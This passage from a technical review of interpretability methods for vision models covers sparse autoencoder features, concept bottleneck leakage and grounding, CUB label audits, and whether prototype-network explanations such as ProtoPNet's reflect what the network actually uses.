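This penalises only the strengths that selection throws away, so it doesn't shrink the rest. The mask $\mu$ limits the penalty to features selected for at least one image in the batch. Without the mask, the penalty would kill many features that are never selected, because nothing counteracts it. In one test with 8,192 features, removing the mask raised the number of dead features from 25 to 933.

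An alternative penalises the ratio of two norms:

$$R_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\lVert \mu \odot a^{(i)} \rVert_1}{\lVert \mu \odot a^{(i)} \rVert_2}$$

For strengths of (2, 2, 2, 2), the ratio is $8/4 = 2$, and for (4, 0, 0, 0) it is 1. Squaring these ratios gives 4 and 1, roughly the number of features that contribute substantially. Doubling every strength leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty doesn't cause shrinkage.

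Jacquier and colleagues trained autoencoders on three backbones and two image collections, with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128 and three runs of each. Their main measure is monosemanticity, the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, with more weight on strong activations. The table gives the results for ImageNet with $k = 64$.

| Backbone | No penalty | Penalty on discarded strengths | Ratio penalty |
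|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |

The activations were as easy to reconstruct as before, or slightly easier. The ratio penalty improved monosemanticity less, but it concentrated more of the information in the strongest features, so a classifier limited to a few of them was more accurate.

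The similarity between images comes from the same backbone that the autoencoder decomposes, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a person would group the images together. Jacquier and colleagues also checked the features against class labels. For the supervised transformer with $k = 32$, the penalty on discarded strengths raised the average share of a feature's activating images that belonged to its main class from 24 to 38 per cent. This measure gives more independent evidence, but it favours features that specialise in one class, and Norrenbrock and colleagues deliberately avoid such features.

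Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, address features that are active in scattered places, such as a "park bench" feature that also responds to grass. They group neighbouring patches that the model's attention mechanism links, and penalise features that don't respect these regions. One of their penalties is based on group sparsity. For a table $Z$ with a row for each patch and a column for each feature, its standard form is

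$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_i Z_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

The sum in the first penalty is 2 if one feature covers all four patches of a bench at strength 1, but 4 if four different features each cover one patch at that strength, so the penalty favours a single feature for the whole bench. A second penalty favours different features for different regions. In one layer of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, the overlap between features and coherent regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Like total variation on attribution maps, these penalties rely on neighbouring patches often showing the same thing, but they act on features that may have a meaning of their own.

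### Naming features and using them in a classifier

To name the features automatically, Rao and colleagues train the autoencoder on CLIP and use its shared space for images and text. If feature $c$ were the only active one, the decoder's output would simply be its direction $p_c$, so they look for the word whose CLIP vector is most similar to it. With $\mathcal{T}(v)$ for the vector of word $v$, the name is

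$$s_c = \arg\max_{v}\; \cos\big(p_c, \mathcal{T}(v)\big)$$

The candidate names were the 20,000 most frequent English words, and the results depend heavily on this list. When the researchers removed "bridge", two features were named "prague" and "lisbon". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", the same features got those names instead. In a user study, names were more accurate for features whose directions closely matched a word, and some features without a close match had no consistent meaning.

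The named features then serve as a concept bottleneck. Rao and colleagues train the autoencoder once, on a general collection of captioned photographs, and fit a sparse linear classifier on its features for each new task. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the classifier reached 72.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.3 for a linear classifier on the original CLIP features and 67.5 for Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free bottleneck.

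They also tested whether the features could be used to correct a classifier. On a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph matched the bird to its usual background, they gave each class five concepts and then deleted those that didn't describe birds. Accuracy rose from 82.8 to 89.4 per cent overall, and from 57.5 to 71.3 per cent for waterbirds on land.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) names features from images instead of from directions. A multimodal language model describes what the photographs that most strongly activate a feature have in common. Another language model then rejects concepts that are hard to see, describe the background or don't help to distinguish the classes. This should remove many shortcuts, but the remaining concepts no longer show everything the backbone represents.

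### Using words as the dictionary

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, skip the naming step by using words as the dictionary. They take the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of image captions, after removing near-duplicates. The CLIP vectors of these phrases form the columns of $C$. For an image with CLIP vector $a$, SpLiCE solves the following problem, in the form given by *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025):

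$$\min_{w}\; \lVert a - C w \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Bhalla and colleagues also require every weight to be zero or more, because a negative weight on "tiger" would have no clear meaning. They recommend using 10 to 30 concepts per image. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy somewhat different regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image vector from the image vectors and the average text vector from the text vectors. SpLiCE requires no training, but it has to solve for the weights again for every image.

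The method assumes that CLIP represents a scene as the sum of its parts. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues put two images in opposite corners of a blank picture and tried to express the combined picture's CLIP vector as a weighted sum of the two original images' vectors. For ImageNet, the best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the combined picture's vector. They consider this preliminary evidence for the assumption. But a cosine of 0.76 leaves about two-fifths of the vector's squared length unexplained, so CLIP is only roughly additive even in this simple case.

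SpLiCE's reconstructions also differ noticeably from the original CLIP vectors, yet they classify images nearly as well. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the information lost is mostly unrelated to meaning. Applied to the whole CIFAR-100 dataset, the method showed that "woman" and "swimwear" often occur together, a correlation that a classifier could easily learn.

### Rotating the features

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, question whether a larger dictionary is necessary. Perhaps CLIP's 768 numbers are hard to read only because each concept is spread over many of them. Their method, CEDAR, looks for a rotation $U$ that concentrates each image's information in a few coordinates. EPIC also re-expresses features with an invertible matrix, but CEDAR chooses its matrix by how well a few coordinates can rebuild the whole:

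$$\min_U\; \mathbb{E}_a \Big\lVert a - \big(U^{-1}\,\Pi_k(U(a - b)) + b\big) \Big\rVert_1$$

Here $b$ is the average vector, and $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ coordinates furthest from zero. Only this selection loses information, because the rotation can be reversed exactly. Each new axis is named after the closest word, as in Rao and colleagues' method.

Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR with four sparse autoencoders with 6,144 features each. They tuned every method to leave the same share of the variation in CLIP's vectors unexplained, then counted the active features per image.

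| Method | 25% unexplained | 30% unexplained | 35% unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Top-k | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Matryoshka | 8.1 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| L1 penalty | 27.3 | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| CEDAR | 11.5 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

BatchTopK needed the fewest features. It selects the strongest features across a whole batch, so some images can have more than others. CEDAR did about as well as the ordinary top-k autoencoder at 35 per cent but clearly worse at 25 per cent. The count is slightly unfair to CEDAR, since picking one feature out of 6,144 conveys more information than picking one out of 768. When Kubaty and colleagues allowed for this, CEDAR came second at 30 and 35 per cent. In a small study, people tended to prefer CEDAR's concepts to those of the Matryoshka autoencoder.

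They conclude that much of the apparent entanglement in CLIP comes from the choice of axes. The results support this for coarse descriptions, but less so for detailed ones. A rotation of CLIP's space has only 768 axes, all at right angles. In the two-unit example it would have only two, too few to give "water", "feathers" and "beak" an axis each. CEDAR can also keep negative coordinates, so Bhalla and colleagues' question about the opposite of a tiger applies to it too.

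### Steering discovery with labels

Without labels, a sparse autoencoder may merge several concepts into one feature or split one concept among several. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, prevent this by deciding in advance which features may be active. They give each concept its own block of ten numbers. If a training example lacks the concept, its block is zero, and if the example has the concept, the block contains learned values that are the same for every such example. With $X$ for the activations, $Y$ for these blocks, $\sigma$ for a function such as ReLU and $W$ for the decoder, they minimise

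$$\lVert X - W\sigma(Y) \rVert_2$$

The labels already make $Y$ sparse, so the loss needs no L1 penalty. An encoder is also unnecessary, although one can be added for new inputs.

They tested the method on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, using the internal representations of about 1,500 text prompts. To change a character's hair from brown to blond, they replaced one block with another without changing the prompt. This worked in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including those with combinations missing from the training prompts. However, the edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture. They haven't tested the method on an image classifier.

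Because the method relies on these labels, it can't discover a concept that nobody has listed. El Harzli and colleagues describe two approaches that combine labels with discovery. AlignSAE adjusts sparse features to fit a set of human concepts, and CASL adds supervised alignment to an unsupervised autoencoder. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines sparse autoencoders with a concept bottleneck and reports that changing the resulting features in an image generator gave cleaner pictures than changing those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

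## Whether a concept score measures the concept it names

Labels specify what a concept should mean, but they don't determine what the model's score measures. One fault is leakage, where the scores or embeddings carry class information that the concept names don't express. Another is poor grounding, where a score depends on something other than the image evidence a person would use. For example, a score for "red wing" might depend on the shape of the head. A concept bottleneck model can have both faults and still predict its concepts and classes accurately.

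### How a score can carry the species

Suppose two equally common species both have red wings, and a model has to tell them apart using only its score $s$ for "red wing". The true answer is "yes" for both, so it doesn't help. But if the model gives the first species a score of 0.51 and the second 0.58, the label predictor can learn the rule

$$P(\text{second species}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-100(s - 0.545)}}$$

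The model gives the second species a probability of 3 per cent when the red-wing score is 0.51 and 97 per cent when it is 0.58, so it identifies both species. A reader would take both scores to mean roughly "probably red". If a person sees the red wing on a bird of the first species and corrects the score to 1, the model becomes certain that the bird belongs to the second species.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this formally. Mutual information, $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. With $C_i$ for the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ for the model's representation of it and $Y$ for the class, there is task leakage if

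$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

In the example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0 bits. A similar inequality, with another concept in place of $Y$, defines leakage between concepts.

Joint training can reward a classifier for encoding the class in small differences between concept scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a classifier that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, although both animals have fur and tails. Lowering the score of a concept that is present from 0.95 to 0.93 adds about 0.02 to the concept loss, whereas separating two equally likely classes removes up to 0.69 from the class loss.

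### Evidence of leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, graded arthritis in knee X-rays using bottlenecks with a single concept. For comparison, they trained a predictor on that concept's true value. Depending on the concept, the typical error was 0.59 to 0.80 grades with the true value but only 0.44 to 0.50 with the jointly trained model, so that model's concept score must have carried information beyond the concept. Models trained independently or sequentially did about as well as the true value, which suggested that joint training caused this.

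Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak too. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of MNIST digits and trained a network to score "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always "no". A second network then used the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. Its accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent. A soft score for "is a 4" reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance differs between the other digits.

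The concepts don't need to mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and treated which side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. The task was to tell odd from even among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

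High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a class depends on the named concepts, particularly when there are many of them.

One of Havasi and colleagues' joint models, trained with very little weight on the concepts, identified 82.1 per cent of the birds in CUB but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1 per cent of them. Correcting the concepts made the joint and sequential models less accurate, because each correction erased some of the information encoded in the scores. Koh and colleagues had found that corrections helped similar models, perhaps because their corrections replaced scores with values typical of the training images instead of 0 and 1.

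### Testing where a score comes from

Margeloiu and colleagues computed saliency maps for individual concepts to check whether each concept's score relied on the matching part of the image. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. They caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this check.

A more direct test is to alter the image and measure how the score changes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues covered up either the body part that a CUB concept describes or an unrelated part. The table gives the average change in the concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

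| Model | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |

Covering the part of an image that a concept describes affected the prediction for that concept barely more than covering a different part. In one photograph, the model still predicted the same "tail colour" after the tail was removed.

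A model can predict one attribute of a bird without looking at it because birds' attributes are strongly correlated. Raman and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such a predictor. Suppose five other attributes each imply a brown tail with 95 per cent certainty, and each occurs independently in half the photographs. The bound on the error is then $0.05 + 0.5^5$, or about 8 per cent, for a predictor that never uses the tail.

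They also made artificial images in which the shapes at different positions were independent. A standard bottleneck did much better on the same test: covering the relevant shape changed a concept's score by 0.50, and covering another shape changed it by 0.05. However, an optimiser free to alter the pixels outside the relevant shape's position could still move the score across almost its full range. This test is severe because the altered images look like nothing in the training data, but it shows that uncorrelated concepts don't guarantee grounding.

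### What the CUB labels can teach

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of where concept models get their accuracy on CUB. They first compared the original per-image labels with the class-level labels that most researchers use, which Koh and colleagues made by majority vote within each species. The two sets agree on only about 82 per cent of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels annotators were certain about raises agreement to just 84 per cent, so annotators' uncertainty can't be the main cause of the disagreement.

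Part of the disagreement arises because some of a species' typical attributes aren't visible in every photograph, such as the legs of a swimming bird. Majority voting also erases differences between males and females or between seasonal plumages. Some labels are plainly wrong, because only one person labelled each photograph. One annotator described the body and tail of a bird when only its head was visible. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent.

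This changes what a high concept accuracy means. A model that predicted exactly what the annotators saw would match the class-level labels only 82 per cent of the time. Saralajew and colleagues' concept embedding model matched the class-level labels 95 per cent of the time and the per-image labels 81 per cent of the time. To do so well on the class-level labels, it must partly have recognised the species and predicted that species' typical attributes.

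The audit then tested how accurately species can be identified from the attributes alone. Class-level labels are unsuitable for this test because each species has its own list of attributes, so a lookup table would be right every time. With per-image labels, the best of several classifiers reached 37.5 per cent accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues treat this as a reference point rather than a ceiling, since the labels contain errors and a photograph can show degrees of redness that a yes-or-no label omits. Still, concept models commonly identify the species with more than 70 per cent accuracy.

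### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether each model's concept scores account for its predictions by freezing the model and fitting a new linear classifier, called a probe, to the scores.

| Model | Training labels | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| Concept embedding | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |
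| Standard, joint | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Standard, joint | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |

A probe on the concept embeddings instead of the scores recovered 75.0 and 68.6 per cent, so the missing information was in the embeddings. The standard model's small gap doesn't rule out leakage. When the model was trained on per-image labels, its scores supported 57 per cent accuracy, far more than the 37.5 per cent that the true labels support.

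The next experiment examined how this information enters the scores. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that gives each concept $i$ its own feature vector $z_i(u,v)$ at every location and compares it with a learned vector $p_i$:

$$s_i = \max_{u,v}\, \cos\big(z_i(u,v),\, p_i\big)$$

The researchers used the cosine because a long feature vector can otherwise raise many scores at once. In a standard model, vector length explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the angle, which measures how well the features match the concept, explained almost none. They trained the new model on class-level concept labels, without a loss term for species, and varied the receptive field by replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with BagNets of different patch widths.

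| Backbone | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the species information in the ResNet's scores evidently came from outside any small patch. Joint training restored some of that information. With 33-pixel patches, joint training raised the probe's accuracy to 55 per cent, while concept accuracy fell to 71 per cent.

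Leakage can't explain the whole decline in the table. A 9-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a wing, so the concepts also become harder to recognise, and 16 per cent is well below what the true attributes support. The 43 and 37.5 per cent figures aren't directly comparable either, because the first comes from class-level training and the second from per-image labels. With per-image training, the 33-pixel model's scores supported only 25 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the backbone may alter more than its receptive field.

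### The head as a stand-in for other parts

Small patches let readers trace a score to the exact place that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often the 33-pixel model's strongest patch for a concept lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in images 224 pixels wide.

| Body part | Class-level training | Per-image training |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
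| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model predicted many body, wing and tail concepts from the head. This works because the head often identifies the species, and the species determines every label. A small receptive field limits the model to local evidence, but that evidence can still come from the wrong part of the bird.

Finally, they blurred the part that each concept describes. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the score fell by an average of 0.437. Blurring the head reduced the scores of head concepts by 0.755, but blurring the other parts reduced the scores of their concepts by an average of only 0.135, which is consistent with the model using the head as a stand-in for those parts.

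In the concept embedding model, whose scores are probabilities from 0 to 1, blurring the relevant part of the image lowered the score by 0.034 on average, compared with 0.031 for an unrelated part. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases. The small drop may partly reflect the scale, since a score near 1 barely moves even when the network's internal value changes a lot. If that value falls from 6 to 4, the score only falls from 0.998 to 0.982. But people read the score, and they could learn little from it about why the predicted species changed.

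### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embedding models, argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Concept lists are usually incomplete, as with the six concepts for 256 classes of faces, so an accurate model needs some information from outside the list.

Leakage is benign, on this view, if it meets two conditions. Suppose we can split the model's representation into parts that a person's corrections change and a residual $R$ that they leave alone. With $X$ for the image, the first condition is

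$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

This means that the residual contains whatever the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts. The second condition is that each concept's own contribution to the class stays in the part that a correction changes. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the class error after replacing every concept with its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

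The main test used 22 of CUB's 112 concepts, plus 500 unlabelled units that could encode any information. With the additional loss, this leaky model identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained bottleneck. It recognised the concepts about as well as the independent model, and correcting its concept predictions raised its accuracy. For a typical species, 4.3 of the leaky model's five largest weights were also among the independent model's top five, compared with 2.0 without the additional loss. Two training runs of the independent model shared 4.5.

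These results show convincingly that corrections can be useful despite leakage, but they are weaker evidence that people can understand the model. Five large weights may account for little of a prediction when hundreds of smaller ones together contribute much more, as in the label-free models that Srivastava and colleagues tested. The experiment also used class-level labels and included no check of which part of the image produced a score, so a "red wing" score based on the head could have passed every test.

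In reply to the first objection, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a leak-free model also can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. This seems to confuse explaining a prediction with getting it right. The concepts in a leak-free model do account for its prediction, even if they aren't enough to identify the bird.

Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign and that not every gain in accuracy is a defect, but they want researchers to find the source of a gain before crediting it to the concepts. The two papers disagree about whether CUB's full list is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga considers it complete because each species has its own class-level list, whereas Saralajew and colleagues consider it incomplete because the attributes recorded for individual photographs yield such low accuracy.

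### Which remedies work

Hard scores are rounded to 0 or 1, so 0.51 and 0.58 both become 1. Havasi and colleagues pass only hard scores to the label predictor, and predict each concept from those already predicted so that the model can learn which concepts occur together. Their model identified 81.7 per cent of the birds in CUB and got all 112 concepts right for 81.4 per cent. Correcting its concepts also improved its bird identification. When the concept list is incomplete, they add a separate channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, which users can switch off when they need a full explanation.

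But with class-level labels, getting all 112 concepts right amounts to identifying the species. We would expect those two percentages to be nearly equal if the model recognises the bird and then lists its typical attributes. In the audit, rounding the concept embedding model's scores reduced the probe's accuracy from 52 to 39 per cent after training on per-image labels, but left it at about 70 per cent after training on class-level labels. Rounding removes any species information carried by the scores' exact values, but the pattern of ones and zeros can still encode the species.

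Per-image labels improve grounding, as the results for the body and wing show, but they don't stop leakage. The concept embedding model's gap was twice as large with them. They are also noisy, so better labels would need several annotators per photograph and a record of which parts are visible.

Other remedies change how the model is trained. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds three alignment losses to the usual concept and class losses, and uses CUB's body-part positions to test which parts of the image the scores come from. Saralajew and colleagues object that such losses encourage locality without guaranteeing it, because a location in a deep feature map needn't correspond to the same place in the image. General-purpose methods did worse. In Raman and colleagues' tests on artificial images, penalizing large weights and training on altered images each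 either left the scores sensitive to irrelevant pixels or reduced accuracy. Training on more varied combinations of concepts did make scores steadier across ordinary images.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) penalise any information in a concept's representation that isn't relevant to that concept. This addresses leakage directly, but it can't ensure grounding if the labels depend on the species. In that case, information about a bird's head that reveals its species is relevant to the "red wing" label, so the penalty doesn't remove it.

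### Concept scores on damaged images

A grounded score should change when the evidence for its concept disappears and stay fairly steady otherwise. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (November 2026), Zhang, Prasse and colleagues tested steadiness by adding noise, fog, missing pixels and seven other kinds of damage to photographs. They studied label-free bottlenecks, post-hoc bottlenecks and DCBM, whose concepts are clusters of image crops. All three used the same frozen CLIP backbone.

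The worst damage lowered accuracy by up to 66 percentage points on ImageNet and 73 on CUB. At the highest severity, CLIP's embeddings of the damaged images still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 with those of the clean images. But the highest-scoring concept in the explanation changed for 82 to 91 per cent of ImageNet photographs, depending on the model, and for 89 to 100 per cent of those from CUB.

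DCBM shows how a small change can have this effect. Removing random pixels from a photograph of a cockatoo lowered the score of its top concept from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The model divides each score by its usual spread, here 0.00003, so the final layer's input for that concept fell from 4.4 to 1.6. The model then predicted "American egret" and listed new concepts that fit that label, with nothing to indicate an error.

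Some of these changes may be appropriate, because severe damage can hide a concept from people too. The cockatoo case is more troubling because the damage was only moderate. Zhang and colleagues found that some concepts shift much more than others. When they removed the least stable ones and retrained the final layer, accuracy at medium severity rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB, whereas removing the same number at random never helped. But a stable score doesn't necessarily measure the concept it names, since one that always followed the head would survive this selection if the head remained recognisable.

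### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The audit tested grounding but not corrections, and Espinosa Zarlenga tested corrections but not grounding. An experiment that combined them would compare a leaky model trained with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ and a bottleneck with hard scores, using the same per-image labels from several annotators. Researchers would then

1. edit photographs so that one attribute changes and the rest of the bird stays the same, for example by turning a brown wing red, and check that the score for that attribute changes and the others don't;
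2. ask people to correct the scores from what they can see in each photograph, without telling them the species;
3. measure whether the corrections improve species accuracy, especially for females, young birds and others that don't match their species' typical list.

If the leaky model passed these tests and remained more accurate, there would be little reason to prefer the hard bottleneck for making and correcting predictions. If its "red wing" score hardly changed when the wing turned red, or if corrections helped only when they came from the species' list, its scores would be measuring something other than the concepts they name.

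## Whether prototypes and discovered features mean what they show

A concept score has a name, so researchers can test whether it measures the named concept. Prototypes and sparse autoencoder features usually start without names, and readers infer what they stand for from pictures, all of which can mislead. The pictures may show the training patch a prototype comes from, a box around its match in a new photograph, or the images that activate a feature most.

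### Matching a head to a stomach

ProtoPNet's explanations present two patches as looking alike, but the network only measures how close their feature vectors are. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can interpret these explanations only if the network's similarity scores match human judgments of which patches look alike. They found patches that look alike to people but that the network scores as dissimilar, and patches that look different to people but that it scores as similar.

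First they took a correctly classified bird photograph $x$ and a prototype $p$ that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype matched to the bird's head. They then searched for faint noise $\delta$ that would move the match elsewhere, by maximising

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{l \in T} \text{sim}\big(z_l(x+\delta), p\big) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l \in S} \text{sim}\big(z_l(x+\delta), p\big)$$

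Here $z_l$ is the feature vector at location $l$, $S$ contains the locations of the original match and $T$ contains the new ones, such as the stomach. Each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the stomach with a higher similarity than the head had before the change, but it still predicted the right species.

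With a ResNet-34 backbone, the attack worked on 93 per cent of 200 photographs. That figure is somewhat generous, because Hoffmann and colleagues counted the attack as a success if it moved any one of a photograph's five strongest matches. Training the network on deliberately altered images reduced the success rate to 27 per cent, but accuracy fell from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent.

Carefully designed noise fools most neural networks and rarely occurs by accident, so this result alone might not worry a user. Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment needed no attacker. They applied strong JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. A similar difference could arise if photographs of different species came from different sources. People can barely see the compression, but when the researchers removed it from the test photographs,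 similarities to the top prototypes dropped sharply and accuracy fell from 82.1 to 46.1 per cent. The photographs of the other 100 species hadn't changed, so accuracy on the affected species must have fallen to roughly 10 per cent. The network had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species, yet its explanations showed only parts of birds.

Compressing randomly chosen training photographs of every species made the similarities much steadier and brought accuracy on uncompressed photographs to 77.7 per cent. This works when somebody knows which artefact to vary, but a hospital that combines scans from several machines may not.

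Neither experiment measures how often the network and people disagree about ordinary photographs. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate how alike many matched patches look, without showing them the network's scores, and by including photographs from different cameras and in different light. If the ratings rose steadily with the scores, Hoffmann and colleagues' examples would matter mainly for security and for badly assembled datasets.

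### Changes outside the box

A match can look convincing even though the box around it leaves out part of what caused it, because the features inside the box may draw on most of the image. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* defines misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that somebody can cause by altering only pixels outside the highlighted region:

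$$\Delta = \max_{x'} \big\lVert \text{sim}(p, f(x)) - \text{sim}(p, f(x')) \big\rVert$$

where $x'$ agrees with $x$ inside the region and $f$ is the backbone. If $\Delta$ is zero, the region accounts for the match by itself.

Trying every alteration is impossible, so the benchmark searches for a damaging one in 40 small steps. It does this for the strongest prototype in every CUB test photograph, then measures how much the similarity falls and how far the box moves. Box movement is 1 minus the ratio of the area the old and new boxes share to the total area they cover. For example, sliding a box sideways by a seventh of its width gives a movement of 25 per cent.

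The table compares four models with and without the benchmark's proposed fixes. TesNet is related to ProtoPNet but projects feature vectors onto prototypes instead of measuring distances.

| Model | Box movement | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before and after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet with remedies | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |
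| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoPool with remedies | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| ProtoTree with remedies | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% → 78.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet with remedies | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% → 81.5% |

One remedy, an alignment loss, compares the similarity map for a training photograph with the map for a copy in which everything outside the highlighted region is blanked out, and penalises the difference. This requires a second run of the network and adds about 40 per cent to the training time. The other remedy covers random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. It adds almost no computation and accounts for much of the improvement. Used alone, it cut ProtoPNet's fall in similarity to 5.0 per cent and raised its accuracy to 78.6 per cent. It also gave TesNet its best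 results when used alone.

These gains are impressive, especially since none of the four models lost accuracy on unaltered photographs. But ProtoPool's boxes still moved almost as much as before. The figures are also lower bounds, because the search can miss damaging alterations.

Local backbones offer a firmer guarantee, because in a BagNet like the one Saralajew and colleagues used, pixels outside a feature's patch can't affect that feature. The benchmark includes a milder version, VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field than the usual ResNet-34. Switching to VGG16 without any other remedy reduced ProtoPNet's fall in similarity from 23.7 to 7.0 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy from 76.4 to 71.0 per cent. Even a perfectly aligned box can mislead a reader, since the network may respond to compression artefacts inside it.

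### How many prototypes guarantee a prediction

A list of valid prototype matches can also leave out the prototypes that decide the class. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a model that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, photograph 1 | Similarity, photograph 2 |
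|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Score for royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

In both photographs, the strongest match is to a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8, so an explanation that shows only the strongest match is the same for both. But the model predicts "royal" for the first photograph and "emperor" for the second.

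Soria and colleagues therefore define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about an image's features such that every image for which those facts hold must get the same class. The simplest kind lists prototypes from the strongest down until no other class can win, as in the woodpecker example. In photograph 1, the royal's beak alone isn't enough. The neck patch is next, with a similarity of 3, so no remaining prototype can exceed 3. Even in the worst case, the emperor then scores $30 + 30 + 21 = 81$ and the royal scores $80 + 15 = 95$. These two prototypes therefore guarantee the prediction, although one of them is evidence for the wrong species.

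Trained models need longer lists than the ten prototypes in ProtoPNet's usual explanation. On CUB, a ProtoPNet needed an average of 239 prototypes, 217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones. The averages were 78 for a dataset of pets and 25 for one of cars.

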